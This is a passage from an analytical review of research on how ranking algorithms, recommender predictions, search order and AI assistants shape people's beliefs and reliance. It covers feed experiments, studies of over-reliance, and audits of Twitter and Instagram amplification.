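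Three of the topics were forecasts that nobody could yet check. One was whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record (it was). The others were whether the S&P 500 share index would be lower at the end of July than at the end of January, and whether President Biden's approval rating would be above 44% (neither happened). The remaining topics, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, were matters of opinion.

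Voters had a 57% chance of upvoting a post that agreed with their existing beliefs, compared with 24% for one that disagreed. Posts with more toxic language drew more votes, upvotes and downvotes combined.

In the second stage, 1,000 other people stated their belief about each topic on a scale from 0 to 100, read three posts about it and then stated their belief again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five rules for choosing the posts.

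| Rule | Posts it selected |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three of the twelve |
| Engagement | Those with the most votes, up or down |
| Personalised engagement | Those with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side |
| Bridging | Those whose upvotes split most evenly between liberals and conservatives |
| Intelligence-based | Those with the most upvotes from the other side plus "pass" votes from the reader's own side |

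Intelligence-based ranking, which Burton had proposed the year before, aims to show people good arguments that their own side tends to ignore.

Burton and colleagues measured consensus by whether people's answers moved closer together. They measured accuracy both for a group's average answer and for its individual members. Individual answers can become more accurate overall even when the group's average does not. Suppose two people put the chance of a record July at 40% and 80%, and July does set a record, so the correct answer is 100%. Their average is 60%, which is 40 points too low. If both then settle on 60%, the average stays the same, but the mean squared error of their individual answers falls from 2,000 to 1,600.

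To compare two rules, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each condition and counted how often one rule's group did better than the other's. A figure of 50% means no difference. The table shows how bridging did on consensus and how intelligence-based ranking did on accuracy, each averaged over three topics.

| Compared with | Bridging gave more consensus | Intelligence-based gave a more accurate group average | Intelligence-based gave more accurate individuals |
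|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

The researchers concluded that personalised engagement ranking produced less consensus and less accurate beliefs than any other ranking rule. Yet readers in that condition rated the posts they saw as more insightful than readers in any other condition, by 0.30 to 0.71 of a standard deviation, and gave them the most upvotes and the fewest downvotes. A survey asking these readers whether they liked their feed would have missed the problem, so stated preferences, like clicks, can fail to guard against false beliefs.

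Personalised ranking was not clearly the worst for accuracy, though. Intelligence-based groups beat random groups more often than they beat personalised ones on both measures of accuracy. Averaging over three very different topics can produce such inconsistencies, and the description "worst of the five" is better supported for consensus than for accuracy.

Ordinary engagement ranking, without personalisation, did best on accuracy. Groups using it beat the intelligence-based groups 83% of the time on the group average and 75% on individual accuracy. Its readers also rated their posts as less civil and more emotional than readers of the other rankings did. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* quotes Burton as saying that the intelligence-based algorithm improved accuracy compared with "both random and engagement-based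 ranking", but this is true only of the personalised version.

The model by Germano and colleagues may explain this result, which appears to weaken the case against engagement ranking. In that model, rewarding shares spreads misinformation when people with extreme views share more than others, and reduces it when everyone shares equally. Burton and colleagues required every participant to cast at least two upvotes and two downvotes on each topic, so moderate people could not stay silent as they often do online. This made voting in the experiment closer to the model's case of equal sharing than activity on a real platform would be.

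Bridging did worse than random selection at producing consensus. One reason may be that the researchers ranked posts by how evenly their upvotes were split between liberals and conservatives, and ignored the total. A post with ten upvotes from each side would outrank one with 150 from liberals and 120 from conservatives, even though the second appealed to far more people on both sides. A rule that also required many upvotes might have done better.

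Luck could explain much of how the rules ranked. Everyone under the ordinary engagement rule saw the same nine posts about the three forecasts. The outcomes were unknown, so no rule could select posts for being right, and a different three forecasts might have favoured a different rule. Drawing thousands of groups doesn't remove this element of luck, because they all come from the same 200 or so people per condition, who read the same few posts. Burton and colleagues found that the effects varied greatly by topic.

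The feeds were also unlike real ones. People stated their opinion, immediately read three posts on a single subject, and then stated their opinion again. The experiment did not test whether the changes lasted. Lorenz-Spreen describes the algorithms as "highly simplified versions" in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*. The experiment does show that selecting which posts people see can by itself change beliefs, because all five rules drew on the same 72 posts and people were randomly assigned to a rule. But the size of the changes can't be generalized to a platform where a post about the S&P 500 appears among posts on unrelated subjects.

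### Mistaken ideas about what other people post

Feeds also give people an impression of one another, including how angry others are and how openly they express it. In *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, William Brady's research group ran four preregistered studies on this with 7,295 participants in a simulated social media environment. Their algorithms ranked posts by both passive and active engagement.

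The engagement-based feeds filled up with moral and emotional political posts aligned with the reader's own side. Participants overestimated how normal it was to post such things. This overestimate statistically accounted for their greater intention to write similar posts.

Suppose 10% of a community's posts express outrage, but the ranking promotes them so heavily that they make up 30% of the posts a reader sees. Even a reader who counts perfectly will conclude that 30% of the community's posts express outrage. To correct the figure, the reader would need to know how strongly the ranking favours outrage, which platforms rarely disclose. Like Bahg's learners, the reader mistakes a selected sample for a representative one.

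*Algorithm-mediated social learning* (Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues, 2023) describes biases that affect an earlier step, when people's attention to moral and emotional posts pushes those posts up the ranking. Even a reader without those biases would get a false picture from a feed that other people's reactions had shaped.

Accuracy is unusually easy to judge here because researchers can count how often people in the simulation post each kind of content. A calmer feed can also mislead people about what others think, even if it is more pleasant to read. A bridging algorithm showed participants fewer moral and emotional political posts, but they then underestimated how common some of these posts were. In the invented community, a feed with only two outraged posts in 100 would make the neighbours seem less outraged than they are.

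The studies measured intentions to post in a simulation, where participants had no friends to offend or followers to gain. Northwestern University's *Engagement-based algorithms amplify outrage and toxic political content* (2026) describes a later field experiment in which Brady's group tested a redesigned feed on the social network Bluesky.

### People who overrate their eye for false news

Some people may already be overconfident when they open a social media app. In *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility*, Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues (2021) surveyed 8,285 Americans, asking them to judge the accuracy of headlines shown as they appear on Facebook and to rate their own ability to spot false news against other people's.

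About 90% of respondents said they were above average. Three in four overrated themselves, and the average respondent ranked themselves 22 percentiles too high. Those who scored in the bottom quarter on the headline task placed themselves at about the 63rd percentile, while those in the top quarter placed themselves at about the 74th. Self-ratings correlated only weakly with skill, at about 0.1.

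The researchers ran two surveys and had browsing records for some of the participants in each. Of the 1,780 people with records in the first survey, 6.5% visited a site known for false news. People near the top of the overconfidence scale were about 6 percentage points more likely to do so than people near the bottom. The researchers found no significant link in the second survey, which had records for only 767 people. Overconfident people were no more likely to visit mainstream news sites, so they weren't just reading more news overall. They were also more willing to like or share false stories, especially ones that suited their politics.

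The survey asked people to judge true and false claims about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. Overconfident people were worse at telling them apart, but they did not believe the false claims significantly more than others did, so much of their difficulty must have come from doubting true claims.

All these links are harder to interpret because Lyons and colleagues measured overconfidence by subtracting a person's actual percentile from the percentile the person claimed. Someone at the 12th percentile who claims the 63rd scores 51, while someone at the 88th who claims the 74th scores −14. This 65-point difference comes entirely from skill, since the more skilful person also made the higher claim. A link between overconfidence and visits to false news sites could simply mean that people who are bad at spotting false news visit those sites more often.

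Lyons and colleagues checked for this with a second measure of overconfidence that removed the effect of actual ability, and overconfidence still explained some of the differences in behaviour. They also say their design can't show whether overconfidence causes the behaviour. Reading false news that flatters people's opinions might make them overconfident.

In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024) separate confidence from skill by showing people images so fuzzy that everyone is more or less guessing, then asking how many they think they got right. Since skill hardly matters, people who think they did well must be generally confident.

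*Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate* (Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 503 people took this test and then judged ten true and ten false headlines. People with more general confidence were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but the link did not reappear when the researchers repeated the study with 498 people recruited through another survey company. The evidence that overconfidence as a trait makes people vulnerable to false news is therefore suggestive at best. Psychologists also still disagree about how stable the trait is.

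Confidence in a particular answer was a much better sign of whether it was right. In both of Banerjee's samples, people were more likely to be right about a headline when they felt surer than usual. But *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news*, which used deliberately ambiguous news, found that people were about as accurate when sure as when unsure. The headlines may explain the difference. People who know something about a subject can feel whether they are recognising a fact or guessing, but a vague headline may not contain a fact they can recognise.

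The personalised learners in the alien experiment were even worse off, because their confidence rose where they lacked knowledge. Their experience had been consistent, and nothing in it hinted at the categories the algorithm had left out. If real feeds have the same effect, they would make confidence a less reliable guide for people judging what they read. The headline studies can't show whether this happens, because none of their participants were using a feed personalised by an algorithm.

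### When people know about the filter

Bahg's learners didn't know that an algorithm had hidden part of the alien world from them. In *When Personalization Backfires*, Zhong and Deng (2026) tested how people react when they are told about a filter. They showed 200 people identical reviews, described either as a summary of all reviews or as a selection matched to the reader's preferences. People who thought the reviews were filtered were less confident in their decisions, and wondered what was missing and what the system was trying to do.

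This result is evidence against the idea that personalisation always makes people more confident. It is compatible with the alien experiment, because Bahg and colleagues changed what people saw without telling them, while Zhong and Deng changed only what people believed about the selection. Most social media users know in general terms that an algorithm picks their posts, but few think about it as they read each one.

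A label that lowers confidence isn't necessarily an improvement. The reviews in Zhong and Deng's experiment were the same in both conditions, so the "filtered" label lowered readers' confidence even though their information was no worse. Banerjee and colleagues warn that campaigns against overconfidence could do similar harm if they also weaken people's trust in judgements that are usually right. A useful warning would lower confidence only about the categories a person has never seen. Researchers could check whether a warning does this by telling some of the participants who learned about aliens, before testing them, that the algorithm had left categories out.

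## Laboratory experiments on reliance and independent judgement

The learners in the alien experiment drew their own conclusions from what an algorithm let them see. A system can also supply the conclusion, such as when a streaming service predicts that a viewer will give a film four stars, a shop marks one phone charger as recommended, or a chatbot answers a question. Experiments on reliance test whether people then set aside their own judgement, and whether they end up worse off than they would have been without the system.

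Following advice is often sensible, even when some of it is wrong. Suppose a woman gets 60% of a set of questions right unaided, and her adviser gets 80% right. If she can't tell which of the adviser's answers are wrong, she should accept them all. She will then repeat the adviser's mistakes but still score 80%. Her reliance is excessive if the adviser gets only 50% right and she has had the chance to notice, or if a quick check would have exposed the wrong answers. So the fact that people in an experiment accept bad advice isn't enough to show that they rely on it too much. The experiment also needs questions with right answers, a record of how people do without the advice, and some way for them to recognise that the advice is bad.

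### Ratings that follow the prediction

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to rate films they had rated before. People who saw no prediction mostly gave the same rating again. When people saw a "predicted" rating one point above or below their earlier one, their new ratings moved in the same direction. Users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions, but their ratings still moved.

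Those participants were remembering films, and may have used the number to help them remember. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) removed that possibility by having 206 people watch a sitcom episode that was new to them and rate it straight afterwards on a five-star scale. Most participants also saw a made-up rating of either 1.5 or 4.5, presented as a recommendation system's prediction for them.

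| When the prediction appeared, and how the researchers described the system | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode, no doubts mentioned | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After the episode, no doubts mentioned | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, "early stages of development" | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 on average. Participants were assigned predictions at random, so the groups should have liked the episode about equally, and the gap of 0.70 (0.71 of a standard deviation) is a distortion. Showing the prediction after the episode had about the same effect as showing it before, so it probably changed how people translated their reactions into stars rather than how they watched.

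The last row shows that participants were sensibly less influenced by the system when the researchers described it as a tentative early version. The gap shrank until it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, the 2013 journal version, concludes that the effect isn't purely numerical, because people took account of how reliable the system seemed. Yet even a good system can add little to what people already know about how much they enjoyed a programme they have just watched. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, the same research group found that showing predictions as graphics distorted people's ratings less than showing them as numbers, though no design removed the distortion.

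Two further experiments used a working recommendation algorithm and shifted its predictions up or down. With 197 people and a range of television programmes, ratings were about half a star higher when the predictions were raised than when they were lowered. With 61 people and 40 jokes each, ratings moved by about 0.35 points for every point the researchers added to or subtracted from the prediction.

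That proportion matters because ratings are also training data. Suppose a system predicts four stars for a film that a viewer would otherwise have given two. If the prediction pulls her rating the same 35% of the way towards it, she gives the film 2.7. The company records an error of 1.3 stars instead of 2, so the system looks more accurate than it is, and it is then trained on a rating that overstates how much she liked the film.

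### Choosing the worse product

A viewer's star rating has no correct value to compare it with. Banker and Khetani (2019), in *Algorithm Overdependence*, avoided this problem by offering some products that were plainly worse than others. In their first experiment, 157 people described their phone habits and then chose one of six portable chargers. Two of the chargers were inferior versions of two others, identical except that they cost more or held less charge. Participants were randomly assigned a recommendation for either the better versions or the inferior ones, supposedly based on their habits.

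Without a recommendation, 9.1% of people chose an inferior charger. When the system recommended the inferior ones, 49% did.

Participants might have taken a higher price as a sign of higher quality, so the next experiment offered 143 people headphones that all cost the same. When the system recommended the inferior pair, 32% took it, compared with 2.9% when the system recommended a similar but better pair. Some participants had to choose provisionally before seeing a recommendation, and about eight in ten of them picked the better pair. After a bad recommendation a few minutes later, only 60% still chose it, so some people abandoned a choice they had initially got right.

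In an online experiment with 533 people, 45% chose the inferior charger when it was recommended, against 6.3% when there was no recommendation. The pattern held whether the descriptions listed two attributes or nine, so the effort of comparing the chargers did not explain it either.

This is good evidence of excessive reliance. The information needed to identify the better chargers was on the screen, and most people avoided the inferior ones when they had no recommendation. They took only 80 seconds on average to choose, even with nine attributes to compare. Participants had no particular reason to suppose that the system knew something the descriptions left out, though some may have done so. The evidence is weaker because little was at stake. Many participants took part for course credit, and in the headphone experiment only two randomly drawn people received what they had chosen.

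People who chose the inferior product were less confident in their decision than the others (65% against 74% in the first experiment, and 69% against 84% in the second). If anything, they trusted themselves too little, rather than being made overconfident by the algorithm. Banker and Khetani suggest that people defer to an algorithm when they think it has better knowledge of the subject than they do. To test this, they asked 120 people to choose a treatment for an injured muscle. Among those with no practice at the choice, 21% picked the option the researchers considered inferior when a well-developed system recommended it, compared with 4% when the system was new. But that option was a physiotherapist instead of a cheaper physician, and choosing it is much less clearly a mistake than paying more for an identical charger.

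People don't always follow bad advice. In an experiment that Gavan Fitzsimons and Donald Lehmann published in 2004, people became more likely to choose the better product when human experts recommended an inferior one.

People may also struggle to judge how much a good recommendation algorithm is worth to them. Schleef (2026) measured participants' attitudes to risk so that one algorithm could select options that benefited each person. A second algorithm selected options that benefited a hypothetical platform and left people worse off. On average, people would pay to have the first algorithm, but the amount hardly depended on how much they stood to gain from it. Some paid a lot for a small improvement, while others would not pay for a large one.

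### The order of search results

A search engine recommends pages by ranking some above others. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact*, tested whether that order could change how people vote. They ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. In the first four, Americans read about the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, which almost none of them knew anything about. Each participant had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine that listed 30 real web pages, six to a screen. All participants could open the same pages, but the order varied by group. One group saw the pages that favoured Gillard first, another saw the pages that favoured Abbott first, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

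The researchers reported "vote manipulation power", the percentage increase in the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate. It was 48.4%, 63.3% and 36.7% in three San Diego experiments with 102 people each, and 37.1% in an online experiment with 2,100 people from all 50 states.

These percentages are easy to misread as shares of everyone in the biased groups. In the online experiment, 701 of the 1,400 people in those two groups preferred the favoured candidate before searching, and 961 did afterwards. That is a 37.1% increase on the original 701, but a rise of about 19 percentage points across both groups. The effect is large by this measure and also when the groups are compared with each other. After searching, 70% of those who saw Gillard's pages first would vote for her, compared with 54% of the control group and 33% of those who saw Abbott's pages first. These figures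 are based on counts in the copy of the paper that Epstein (2023) included in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

The search engine manipulation effect has held up in replications, most of them from Epstein's own laboratory. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues tested people from 39 countries on the 2015 British election and found that biased rankings raised support for the favoured candidate by 39.0%. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024), Epstein and Li report that support for the favoured view rose by 25.0% on artificial intelligence, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. Those experiments admitted only people without strong views, and at least the first two date from March 2016. The closest test to a recommendation feed is *The Video Manipulation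 Effect (VME)* (2024), in which the order of YouTube videos about two Australian candidates raised support for the favoured one by 51.5%.

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) point out in *This Is Not What We Ordered* that the order of results in the earlier experiments may have mattered only because it determined which pages people read, not because people deferred to whatever was at the top. The first screen held mostly pages from one side, and few people read much further. To separate the two explanations, they showed people with mild opinions ten results, equally divided between the two sides of a question such as whether zoos should exist, and varied only the order. Most participants changed their attitude somewhat after reading, but the order made no detectable difference. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the pages they had opened.

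If that is right, searchers are more like the alien learners, who generalised from a lopsided sample, than the people who gave up the better headphones. Changing one's mind after reading five persuasive articles is a normal use of evidence. If searchers make a mistake, it is stopping after the first screen and treating it as a fair sample. These experiments cannot show whether anyone relied too heavily on the ranking, because there was no correct vote between Gillard and Abbott. They do show that people with access to the same information reached different conclusions for an arbitrary reason.

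Epstein and colleagues found that a banner warning that the results favoured one candidate cut the increase in that candidate's support from 39.0% to 22.1%, and labels on each result cut it to 13.8%. Only alternating the two sides' pages removed the increase. Among people who saw no warning, those who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. Epstein and Li suggest that this is because people have too much faith in computers. But people who read the top results attentively are more likely both to notice the slant and to be persuaded, which would produce the same pattern.

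A search engine that places one answer above all others gives users even less to compare. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, found that people tended to adopt both the position in such an answer and the reasoning behind it. Users also shape the results through their queries. Someone who types "is running bad for your knees" has already chosen a side, and a tool built for relevance answers the question as worded. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found this effect on Google, ChatGPT and an AI version of Bing. Making the software return broader results did more to loosen people's existing beliefs than trying to change how they searched.

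### Deciding what to share

Feeds put a share button under every post, and engagement-based ranking favours posts that people share. A 2023 study led by Ziv Epstein (not the Epstein of the search experiments) tested how deciding whether to share affects judgement. In the study, 3,157 Americans saw true and false headlines. Some judged only whether each headline was accurate, while others also said whether they would share it. Those who did both were worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

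Each headline in the experiment had a right answer, and a comparison group judged headlines without the distraction, so the results show that the distraction made people less accurate. But the experiment included no recommendation system, and nobody shared anything. It therefore supports criticism of platform design in general more than criticism of ranking. Ranking adds to the problem if it fills the feed with posts that people are inclined to share.

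The distraction explanation implies that people would make better choices about what to share if they stopped to think. Gizem Ceylan, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argued in the same year that many frequent sharers instead post out of habit, because posting has brought them likes and replies so often that seeing a headline is enough to trigger it. They tested 2,476 Facebook users across four studies. In one study, people with strong sharing habits shared, on average, 43% of the eight true headlines and 38% of the eight false ones, while people with weak habits shared 15% and 6%.

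Most of that difference arises because habitual sharers pass on far more of everything. They were also less selective, sharing 1.1 true headlines for every false one, against 2.5 for the occasional sharers. The comparison can't show that habit is the cause, because people who share constantly may differ in other ways, such as caring less whether a story is true. The researchers' experiment with rewards is better evidence. Participants who earned rewards for accurate sharing kept favouring true headlines after the rewards stopped, as one would expect of a habit.

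In six experiments with 951 people, published in 2023, Laura Globig, Nora Holtz and Tali Sharot changed the rewards for sharing by adding "trust" and "distrust" buttons to a simulated platform that already had likes and dislikes. A like can mean that a post is funny or that it annoys the right people, so it rewards false posts almost as readily as true ones. Participants distinguished true posts from false ones better with the trust and distrust buttons than with likes and dislikes. Those who received trust and distrust as feedback shared more true posts relative to false ones, without becoming less engaged. On a live platform, partisans could learn to press "distrust" on whatever they disliked, and these short experiments would not have detected that.

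### Accepting wrong answers from AI

The next experiments used a system that gives a judgement instead of a ranked list. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024) ran a series with 1,401 participants. In one task, people briefly saw twelve faces and said whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. The sets were balanced, so "sad" should have been the answer half the time, but people gave it 53% of the time. A neural network trained on those answers amplified this small bias and answered "sad" 65% of the time. When new participants did the task alongside the network, their own "sad" answers rose from 50% to 56%, and many were unaware of how much it had influenced them. Other people's answers had a weaker effect.

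Glickman and Sharot also tested an accurate algorithm, on a task about moving dots, and people's judgements improved. The same readiness to learn from a machine therefore helped or hurt people depending on whether the system was accurate. Participants who had only glimpsed some faces for half a second had little means of telling a biased network from a good one. The experiment shows how a bias can pass from people to a system and back, enlarged, but it does not show that the participants were foolish to go along with the system.

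Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave 1,372 participants short puzzles whose answers people can check. In a typical one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the tempting answer for the price of the ball, ten cents, is wrong. Participants who had an AI assistant consulted it on more than half the puzzles. The researchers secretly controlled whether its answer was right. In the first experiment, these participants were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without an assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

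On those figures, an assistant that is right with probability *r* changes average accuracy by

25*r* − 15(1 − *r*) = 40*r* − 15

percentage points. The result is positive whenever the assistant is right more than 37.5% of the time, so with almost any useful assistant people would do better by consulting it. The case for excessive reliance rests on the individual puzzle. Substituting ten cents back into the question exposes the error in seconds, and people who would have solved the puzzle alone accepted a wrong answer without doing so. Paying for correct answers and telling people how they had done reduced the problem but did not remove it.

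Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had led them astray. This is closer to the critics' claim than anything in the charger experiments, where people who followed bad advice felt less sure. A chatbot gives reasons in fluent prose, and a reader who follows them may feel that they have worked out the answer themselves. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about 3 points higher than earlier test-takers without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. The study had no group working without AI at the same time, so it can't show how much of the overestimate came from the tool.

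All these experiments measure people while they can use the system. There is little evidence on whether people reason worse once it is gone. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* describes research on developers who used AI while learning to program with unfamiliar tools. Those who had it write or repair their code understood the underlying concepts less well and struggled to find errors, while those who asked it to explain things kept a stronger grasp. In one such experiment, by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), 52 developers learned a new software library, and those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for those without. The test measured what people learned in a single session, not whether they lost an ability they already had. The developers who asked for explanations also chose to work that way, so they may have understood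 more because they were keener students.

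## Audits of what deployed systems amplify

Even if a laboratory experiment shows that a lopsided selection misleads people, an audit is still needed to show what a real platform selects. Most audits test whether a platform amplifies some kind of content, meaning that it shows that content more often or more prominently than a specified baseline would.

### How auditors see a feed

Volunteers can install a browser extension that copies the posts in their feed. Researchers can then study real feeds and ask the users about them, but the method covers only people willing to install the software and usually misses phone apps. Users can also donate data, for example by downloading their viewing history from a platform, but that history often leaves out posts that the platform offered and the user ignored.

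Automated accounts are invented users operated by software, and researchers have often used them to study YouTube. Researchers control everything these accounts do, so they can change one thing at a time, but the accounts have no tastes or weaknesses of their own.

Companies have the most complete records and can randomly assign users to different feeds. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, working inside Twitter, used such an experiment in a 2022 study and found that the personalised timeline amplified right-leaning politicians and news outlets overall. This doesn't show that the timeline exploited a bias, because those posts could have done well for many reasons. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the feed also changes opinions.

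### Why the baseline decides the answer

Jack Bandy and Tomo Lazovich studied abusive posts in another experiment at Twitter. The ranked feed had a lower rate of abusive posts than the chronological one, but its users saw more of them in total. Whether the ranking amplifies abuse therefore depends on whether one measures the rate per post or the total per day. For example, if a woman reads 100 posts a day in a chronological feed and 4% are abusive, she sees four abusive posts. If a ranked feed cuts the rate to 3% but keeps her reading for 200 posts, she sees six.

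Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, had a similar problem with unreliable news sites. They used 18 automated accounts during the 2022 US midterm elections. Each account started by following one Senate candidate and gradually followed others, until five had mostly left-leaning networks, five had mostly right-leaning ones and eight were in between. Twice a day, they saved the first 50 posts from each account's ranked and chronological feeds.

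| Network | Feed | All links | Low-quality links | Share of posts | Share of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | Chronological | 2,412 | 89 | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| Left-leaning | Ranked | 157 | 14 | 0.1% | 9.0% |
| Neutral | Chronological | 4,708 | 496 | 2.5% | 11.0% |
| Neutral | Ranked | 1,237 | 250 | 1.3% | 20.0% |
| Right-leaning | Chronological | 2,394 | 708 | 5.8% | 31.5% |
| Right-leaning | Ranked | 270 | 84 | 0.7% | 29.3% |

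(The percentages are averages across accounts, so they differ slightly from what the counts give.)

The ranked feed contained far fewer links of any kind, so every group saw fewer links to unreliable sites. But the unreliable share of the remaining links rose for left-leaning and neutral accounts. Unreliable links as a share of posts are the better measure of what users were exposed to. Their share of links is the better test of whether the ranking favoured unreliable sources, because a platform could reduce the number of unreliable links simply by hiding all links. The left-leaning result is statistically significant but rests on only fourteen links.

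Counting links also misses falsehoods that people type out. Duskin and colleagues looked for posts about 135 known election rumours, such as the claim that marking a ballot with a Sharpie pen would invalidate it. For right-leaning accounts, at least one such post appeared in 14.2% of chronological sessions and 28.3% of ranked ones. The other groups showed no reliable difference between the two. The researchers counted any post in a collection about these rumours, without checking whether each one was misleading.

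For both rumours and partisan slant, whom an account followed mattered more than which feed it used. The accounts never liked, shared or replied to anything, so the audit measures how the software ranks posts for a user when it has little data beyond their network. It can't show whether the software learns a user's weaknesses.

### Low-credibility posts with unusually wide reach

In *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content*, Corsi (2023) compared tweets' view counts instead of collecting feeds. The data covered about 2.7 million tweets on COVID-19 and climate change from two weeks in January 2023, when Twitter had just begun to release view counts. Corsi sorted the tweets into 16 groups by follower count and engagement, then compared tweets linking to low-credibility and high-credibility sites within each group. Those linking to low-credibility sites got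 19.2% more views among the COVID-19 tweets and 95.8% more among the climate change tweets.

Most of the difference came from the tweets with the most engagement, posted by the accounts with the most followers. The matching was loosest in this group because each measure had only four levels, and the top level could include both an account with tens of thousands of followers and one with millions. If the low-credibility tweets in this group came from larger accounts, they would have got more views under any ranking.

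Matching tweets on engagement causes another problem. If two tweets each draw 1,000 reactions, one from 20,000 views and the other from 30,000, the second drew fewer reactions per view. The ranking may have shown it more often than its engagement warranted, or more of its author's followers may have read it without reacting. View counts can't distinguish between these explanations. Corsi's result is a reason to suspect amplification, but demonstrating it would require a comparison with an alternative feed, which the study lacks.

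Like the link counts, Corsi's measure rates websites rather than individual stories. The most-viewed low-credibility tweet in the top group linked to a *Daily Mail* article about an army unit that monitored critics of lockdown.

### What one Instagram account can prove

*A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (Nexus Project, November 2026) described a new account that followed only Instagram's official account. The Nexus Project, which researches antisemitism, searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the suggested videos. According to Harrison Dupré's *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (2026), nearly every post on the account's home page was antisemitic in less than an hour. Meta, which owns Instagram, replied that the Nexus Project's report contained "factual inaccuracies and misrepresentations".

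Harrison Dupré then tested Instagram with a new account for the news site Futurism, and described the result in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms* (2026). The first searches, for words such as "rabbi" and "Judaism", returned a mix of travel videos and hateful memes. Antisemitic conspiracy theories reached the home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. When Dupré repeated the searches, they returned almost nothing but bigotry.

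A single account is enough to show that Instagram's software can recommend this material to a user who has never followed anyone or liked a post, and that Meta's moderation had not removed the material. The hateful memes in the first search results are especially strong evidence, because the account had no history from which the software could have inferred an interest in them.

The test can't establish that the searches alone changed the feed. Harrison Dupré also tapped on some antisemitic posts and scrolled through the accounts that shared them, and recommendation systems commonly treat such attention as a sign of interest. A useful comparison would have been to make the same searches from a second new account and open only the travel videos. If that feed had also filled with hatred, the searches would explain the change. The test also doesn't measure amplification against a chronological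 feed, which would have been empty because the account followed nobody.

Meta objected that an account created to engage with such content doesn't represent any genuine use. This is a fair objection to any estimate of how many people see these feeds, but it doesn't rebut the evidence that the system can produce them. J-Wire's *Instagram algorithm pushes users toward antisemitic content within days, watchdog warns* describes a test that partly answers the objection, using two accounts that engaged only with mainstream self-improvement posts. Over three days, Instagram offered one of them 59 videos that the researchers could classify, and they judged more than 32% openly or covertly antisemitic. This result comes from only one account, and other people might classify the covert cases differently.

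Collecting examples proves less than measuring how often they appear. The Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Engineered Exposure* (2026) documented 100 inflammatory posts that Instagram recommended over four days in March 2026, with more than 5.3 million likes between them. Nobody can calculate how often Instagram recommends such posts without knowing how many harmless ones the researchers scrolled past. These Instagram tests show that hateful material is available and that the software recommends it, but not that a cognitive bias caused the recommendations.

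### Anger, hostility and what users say they want

When a ranked feed shows angrier posts than a chronological one, users may still prefer those posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter designed to test whether they do.

In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their ranked feed, covering the screen so they couldn't read the tweets early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

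The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Among political tweets, 62% of those in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the political tweets in the ranked feed and 38% of those in the chronological feed. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 of a standard deviation) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

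Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. On politics, then, the ranked feed held people's attention with tweets they said they wanted less than those in a chronological feed. This is the best evidence in these audits that a feed triggers reactions its users don't endorse. The evidence is limited to politics, because across all tweets people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, and they felt a little happier as well as angrier.

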